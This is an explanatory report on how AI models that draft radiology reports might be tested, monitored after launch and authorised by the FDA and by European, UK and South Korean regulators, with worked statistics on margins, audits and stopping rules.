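A study that finds no significant difference in errors may have been too small to detect one. To show that drafts are safe enough, investigators must first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in errors they would accept. They can then conclude that drafts are non-inferior only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin.

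The table assumes that radiologists make critical errors in 3% of reports with or without drafts, and that the study should have 80% power.

| Margin (percentage points) | Extra faulty reports tolerated per 100,000 | Reports needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 18,300 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 73,100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of reports a study needs, so whoever pays for the study has a reason to prefer a wide one. With a wide margin, investigators can also correctly report that drafts were both significantly worse than radiologists' reports and non-inferior to them. In the MAIRA-X study, the published p value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.7 points for the difference of 1.6 points, so a margin of 3 points could have supported both conclusions.

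The right margin depends on what patients gain in return, so no formula gives it. If drafts cut the wait for a report from three weeks to two days, a small rise in minor errors could be worth accepting, since late reports also harm patients. If the only gain is savings for the department, it is hard to see why patients should accept any increase in errors. Neither developers nor radiology managers should set the margin alone. A reasonable panel would include radiologists, the doctors who act on the reports, a statistician and patients, and it would publish the margin before anyone sees the results.

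The panel should set separate limits for dangerous findings, since an overall error rate can hide a rise in missed pneumothoraxes. It should also compare every version with unaided reporting. If each new version only has to be within one point of the previous one, the error rate could rise by almost three points over three updates without any failing the test.

A study with a one-point margin would take about 300 hours of expert grading at two minutes per report. Few hospitals could do that alone, but a group of hospitals using the same model version could share the work, and each could also run a smaller local test.

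### Monitoring after launch

A model can get worse even after passing every test. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* lists software updates, changes in the patient population, and differences in scanners and imaging protocols among the causes. A less obvious cause for the Northwestern model is a new radiologist joining the staff, because the model receives the radiologist's name as an input.

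Professional guidance agrees on the need for monitoring but was mostly written for other tools. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives joint advice on AI in general from five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The Royal College's guidance gives step-by-step advice for the National Health Service but excludes large language model tools. A drafting model is arguably both a diagnostic device and a language model tool, so a hospital would have to adapt the advice.

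A speaker quoted in EMJ's *Ethical AI in Radiology Performance People and Post market Responsibility* (2026) divides the measurements into technical (such as uptime), clinical (such as diagnostic performance) and user-related (such as efficiency), and considers customer surveys no substitute for them. According to the American College of Radiology collaboration's slides, risk should determine what a hospital monitors and how often. For draft reports, a plan along these lines would cover at least the following. The triggers are examples, and each hospital would need to set its own.

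| What to track | How | Possible trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Compare each draft with the signed report, and count added and deleted findings separately from changes of wording | Radiologists add half as many findings as before, with no update to explain it |
| Misses by finding | Reread a random sample without the draft, and trace dangerous findings from later CT scans and procedures | Any signed report that misses a large pneumothorax |
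| Misses by patient group | Add extra audit cases from small groups | A group's miss rate is clearly above the average |
| Failed generations | Count blank, cut-off and duplicated drafts as a share of all eligible scans | More than 1% in a day |
| Version changes | Rerun a fixed local test set, then run the new version in shadow | Any dangerous finding that the old version caught and the new one misses |

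Edits take the least effort of these to collect, because software can log every draft and final report automatically, as it did at Northwestern. They are also the easiest to misread, as the rising acceptance rate in Eun Kyoung Hong's second study showed (covered in Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times*, 2025). A hospital that sees edits fall should therefore audit some of the unedited reports.

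Random audits alone will rarely include enough patients from small groups. If a hospital audits 200 reports a month and 5% of its patients are children, it will see about ten children's reports, too few to detect even a large difference in error rate. The hospital can audit more children's reports, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

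A stopping rule states in advance which result will make a hospital switch off the model's drafts. A hospital that audits 200 signed reports a month and expects errors in 3% of them, or six reports, might stop at 12 or more. It would then have a false alarm in about 2% of months, or once every four years. If the true error rate doubled to 6%, the hospital would have a 54% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month and a 90% chance within three. Until then, a department that signs 5,000 assisted reports a month would issue about 150 extra faulty ones monthly. A larger audit would catch the change sooner. Some events, such as the same draft appearing for a run of different patients, should make the hospital stop the system without waiting for the audit.

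A stopping rule also requires enough radiologists to do the work without the model. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues estimate that the time saved at Northwestern would reduce the number of shifts needed from about 79 to 67. If a department cut those 12 shifts and the rule was then triggered, it would have to either let unread scans pile up or keep using drafts it had just found to be unsafe.

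## What regulators have authorised

A company that wants to sell a model that drafts radiology reports in the United States needs authorisation from the FDA, which regulates medical devices there. By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive said none of them was a generative AI device, meaning one that produces new content such as text. Models that draft reports are generative, so none of them had FDA authorisation.

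That statement is better evidence than a search of the FDA's public list of AI devices. The FDA said in 2025 that it compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and that the list is not comprehensive.

### Why a whole report is a wider claim

Regulators judge a device against its intended use, the purpose its maker claims for it. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, lists the maker's statements, the device's design and the circumstances of its distribution as possible evidence of that purpose.

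Investigators could test a device with a narrow intended use, such as marking suspected pneumothoraxes on adult chest X-rays for a radiologist to check, by measuring its sensitivity and specificity for that one finding. Drafting chest X-ray reports is a broader use because it covers every abnormality a report might mention and every statement that something is normal.

AI-drafted radiology reports could contain thousands of different findings, each with a location, a severity and perhaps a change since the last scan, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). Louis Blankemeier, who heads Cognita, a company whose AI drafts such reports, told Palmer that testing every finding would be infeasible.

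The more findings software checks for, the more accurate it also has to be on each one. Suppose it checks for four findings, with a specificity of 99% for each, and its errors are independent. About 4% of normal scans would get at least one false finding. With 100 findings at the same specificity, 63% would, and getting back to 4% would require a specificity of 99.96% for each finding. Testing for misses also takes more cases as findings are added. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes about 60 positive cases per finding, so four findings would take 240 cases and 100 findings would take 6,000.

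Hallucinations can also take a product outside its intended use. The FDA's briefing paper gives the example of software that summarises a consultation. If the summary includes a diagnosis that nobody raised, the software has gone from summarising to diagnosing.

### Clearance and Breakthrough designation

The FDA has three main routes to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Low- to moderate-risk devices can use the 510(k) route if they are substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. If no predicate exists, the company can make a De Novo request. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 authorised AI devices went through 510(k).

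The first model that drafts radiology reports may not be able to use an existing non-generative device as its predicate. In its briefing paper, the FDA says that a generative device would probably raise different safety questions from a non-generative one, even if both had the same intended use. A De Novo request would then be the obvious route, if the FDA accepted that the risk was no more than moderate. Later products could cite the first as their predicate, so the evidence the FDA demands from that first company matters a great deal.

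DeepHealth's Chest XRay received 510(k) clearance in September 2026. It uses a foundation model, which is broadly trained and adaptable to many tasks, but its intended use is narrow. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the software detects and localises suspected abnormalities in four categories: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum and hila (the central chest and the roots of the lungs), and abnormalities of the pleural space, such as pneumothorax. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes its use as adjunctive, meaning that it supports a radiologist's reading rather than replacing it. Using the same model to write reports would be a new claim, which this clearance does not cover.

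Three companies with drafting software have instead received Breakthrough Device Designation: Cognita in March 2026, Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in November. Palmer explains that the designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, flexible trial design where appropriate, and priority review. It does not mean that the FDA has authorised the device.

Aidoc's breakthrough designation is easy to misread. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the company's product, First Read, would draft text on more than 100 findings. But according to a footnote in Aidoc's announcement (2026), the designation covers only four life-threatening findings, and the FDA has not cleared or approved the device.

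Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, likewise describes its drafting software as "for investigational use only". The company adds that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the remaining 84% are presumably still in development.

The company says that reporting time fell by 49% and that drafts included 63% of the abnormalities radiologists missed. These figures come from a pilot and from internal validation, and neither is an error rate for signed reports. The 63% figure also leaves out how many false findings the drafts contained, which matters because a model that reports findings freely will pick up more of what radiologists miss.

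| Product | Claim | Does a radiologist read the scan? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks suspected abnormalities in four categories | Yes | FDA clearance |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts text on more than 100 findings | Yes | Investigational; designation covers four findings |
| Harrison.ai drafting software | Drafts reports from current and earlier scans, history and past reports | Yes | Investigational; Breakthrough designation |
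| Vara (discussed below) | Reports clearly normal screening mammograms | Not for those mammograms | CE certificate in the EU |

### How the FDA might judge a drafting model

The FDA has not yet decided what evidence it will want. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

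According to Covington, the paper proposes rating risk on two scales, one for what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and one for how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. A draft that a radiologist must sign would presumably rate lower on the first scale than an autonomous report. Rating the consequences is harder because a draft covers both trivial and dangerous findings. A single rating for the whole product would have to reflect the most dangerous findings or obscure them by averaging.

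RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's concern that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample. As an alternative, the FDA suggests a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The device would first undergo benchmark tests, then a clinical check that it works as intended.

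An examiner can ask a trainee doctor about 20 conditions and reasonably assume some competence in the rest, because the trainee learned them in a similar way. But a model can do well on common findings and fail on a rare one, or detect pneumothoraxes from the chest drains used to treat them. To catch such failures, a competency test would need to include image swaps and report separate miss rates for dangerous findings.

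A company can update an AI device without a new submission if the FDA has already accepted its plan for the changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes this predetermined change control plan, in which the company specifies what it will change and how it will assess the result. For example, a company whose model drafts radiology reports could plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it missed no more pneumothoraxes than the current one on a fixed test set. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

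A company that builds a device on another developer's foundation model may not know how or when that model will change. Covington reports that the FDA would hold the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and that the agency has asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect updates. One suggestion in Covington's report is that foundation model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, though Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this would not authorise the model for any medical use.

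### Europe, the United Kingdom and South Korea

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the evidence. The AI Act adds duties for AI inside such devices, including human oversight, but these now apply only from August 2, 2028, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Until then, whether a drafting model can be sold in the EU depends mainly on device law.

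EU device law allows some autonomous reports. Vara, a Berlin company, announced in September 2026 that it had obtained certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* describes the certificate's scope the same way. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms, and the certificate does not cover women with symptoms.

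Vara's claim therefore covers a narrower task than a drafting model's, but with more autonomy. The software answers one question about one kind of scan and can pass any doubtful case to a radiologist, whereas a drafting model has to describe doubtful cases too.

Even for this narrow claim, the evidence does not closely match the use. According to The Next Web, Vara cites PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But they read the mammograms themselves and chose when to use the AI, so the study did not test what happens when nobody reads the mammogram. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one in 10,000 AI-cleared mammograms contains a cancer would take about 30,000 cleared mammograms without a missed cancer.

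Vara also has a monitoring system that returns a site to full radiologist reading if its measurements move outside set limits. A drafting model would need a similar stopping rule. Vara's system can respond quickly to a change of scanner, but a missed cancer may go undetected until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

Certification also doesn't oblige anyone to use a product this way. Some countries' screening guidelines bar autonomous triage, The Next Web reports. An article carried by The Verge Today, apparently from 2022, describes Oxipit's ChestLink, which had a CE mark to report normal chest X-rays by itself. A British company, behold.ai, said it had clearance for a similar product, but UK regulators at the time still required a radiologist to evaluate all the product's decisions.

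South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published guidelines on the approval and review of generative devices in January 2025, ahead of the United States. Such guidelines set out what evidence developers should submit, but each product still needs its own approval.

### Other ways into practice

Companies cannot sell a drafting model before it is authorised, but patients can still have their scans reported with one in a research study. Palmer found that US radiology practices were already using unauthorised models in studies approved by institutional review boards, which oversee the ethics of research on people. These practices included some of Aidoc's customers and practices owned by Radiology Partners, Cognita's parent company. Hartford HealthCare planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

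Hospitals can also build their own models. Northwestern's in-house model was drafting live reports in 2023, well before the FDA had authorised any generative device. The FDA's rules clearly cover companies that sell a product, but it is less clear how they apply to a hospital that only uses its own software. EU device law has an explicit exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. One condition is that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital could also fine-tune a publicly available model such as MedGemma, but it would then take on much of the testing that a manufacturer would otherwise do.

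A third route splits the work between products. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes software, on sale since June, that takes findings from AI models chosen by the practice and puts them into the radiologist's template. The draft can be only as complete as those models. If the template contains "no rib fracture" and none of the models detects rib fractures, the draft could rule one out even though no software checked for it.

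Some text-only tools may fall outside device rules. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that January 2026 guidance on decision-support software could allow wider use of language models in radiology. US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules, but not software that analyses medical images. A model that drafts a report from the scan would therefore not qualify, though one that suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings might.

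### Too slow or too loose?

Harrison.ai has made the most detailed case that US rules are too slow. In October 2025 it petitioned the FDA to let companies with an existing clearance release certain further detection, diagnosis and triage tools without a new 510(k) submission, if they adopted safeguards such as monitoring after release. The petition did not cover report drafting, but the arguments apply to it. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It also argues that companies quietly remove findings from their products to satisfy the regulator, and that the resulting loss of tools for patients is not counted as rejections.

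The FDA refused the petition in April 2026. One reason, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that over several years the agency had put every eventually cleared submission under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of these submissions came from companies that already had a clearance for a similar device. The FDA concludes that experienced companies still need review, while Harrison.ai cites the same record as a sign that the FDA expects too much. To judge between these views, one would need to know what changed during the holds. The reviews protected patients if companies fixed weak devices or dropped unsupported claims, but the delay achieved little if companies only reformatted their results.

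The two sides also disagree about how well radiologists catch a device's mistakes. Harrison.ai supports accepting tests of the software alone as the main evidence, in place of costly studies with readers, because clinicians routinely verify what the AI recommends. In reply to a similar argument in the petition, the FDA said that a patient's true condition may not be known until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. The reader studies support the FDA's position. In the mammography experiment with eye tracking, radiologists found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed than they did unaided. A test of the software alone would have counted the cancers the AI missed, but not how many of them radiologists then overlooked because of it.

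The company has a stronger case for using data from hospitals abroad, because that data could supply rare findings that a single country's test sets lack, though American hospitals would still need local tests.

Critics who find the rules too loose worry most about what happens after release. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are too weak and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people have called for new legal powers over monitoring, although others consider the FDA's existing powers sufficient.

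This dispute is more pressing now that the FDA has asked, in a discussion paper, whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. In April, the FDA had cited the limits of such monitoring as a reason to refuse the petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The two positions are compatible if the FDA itself checks the monitoring plans, which it could not have done under the petition. For drafting models, the plans would have to include blind rereading of signed reports, because incident reports alone would miss most omissions.
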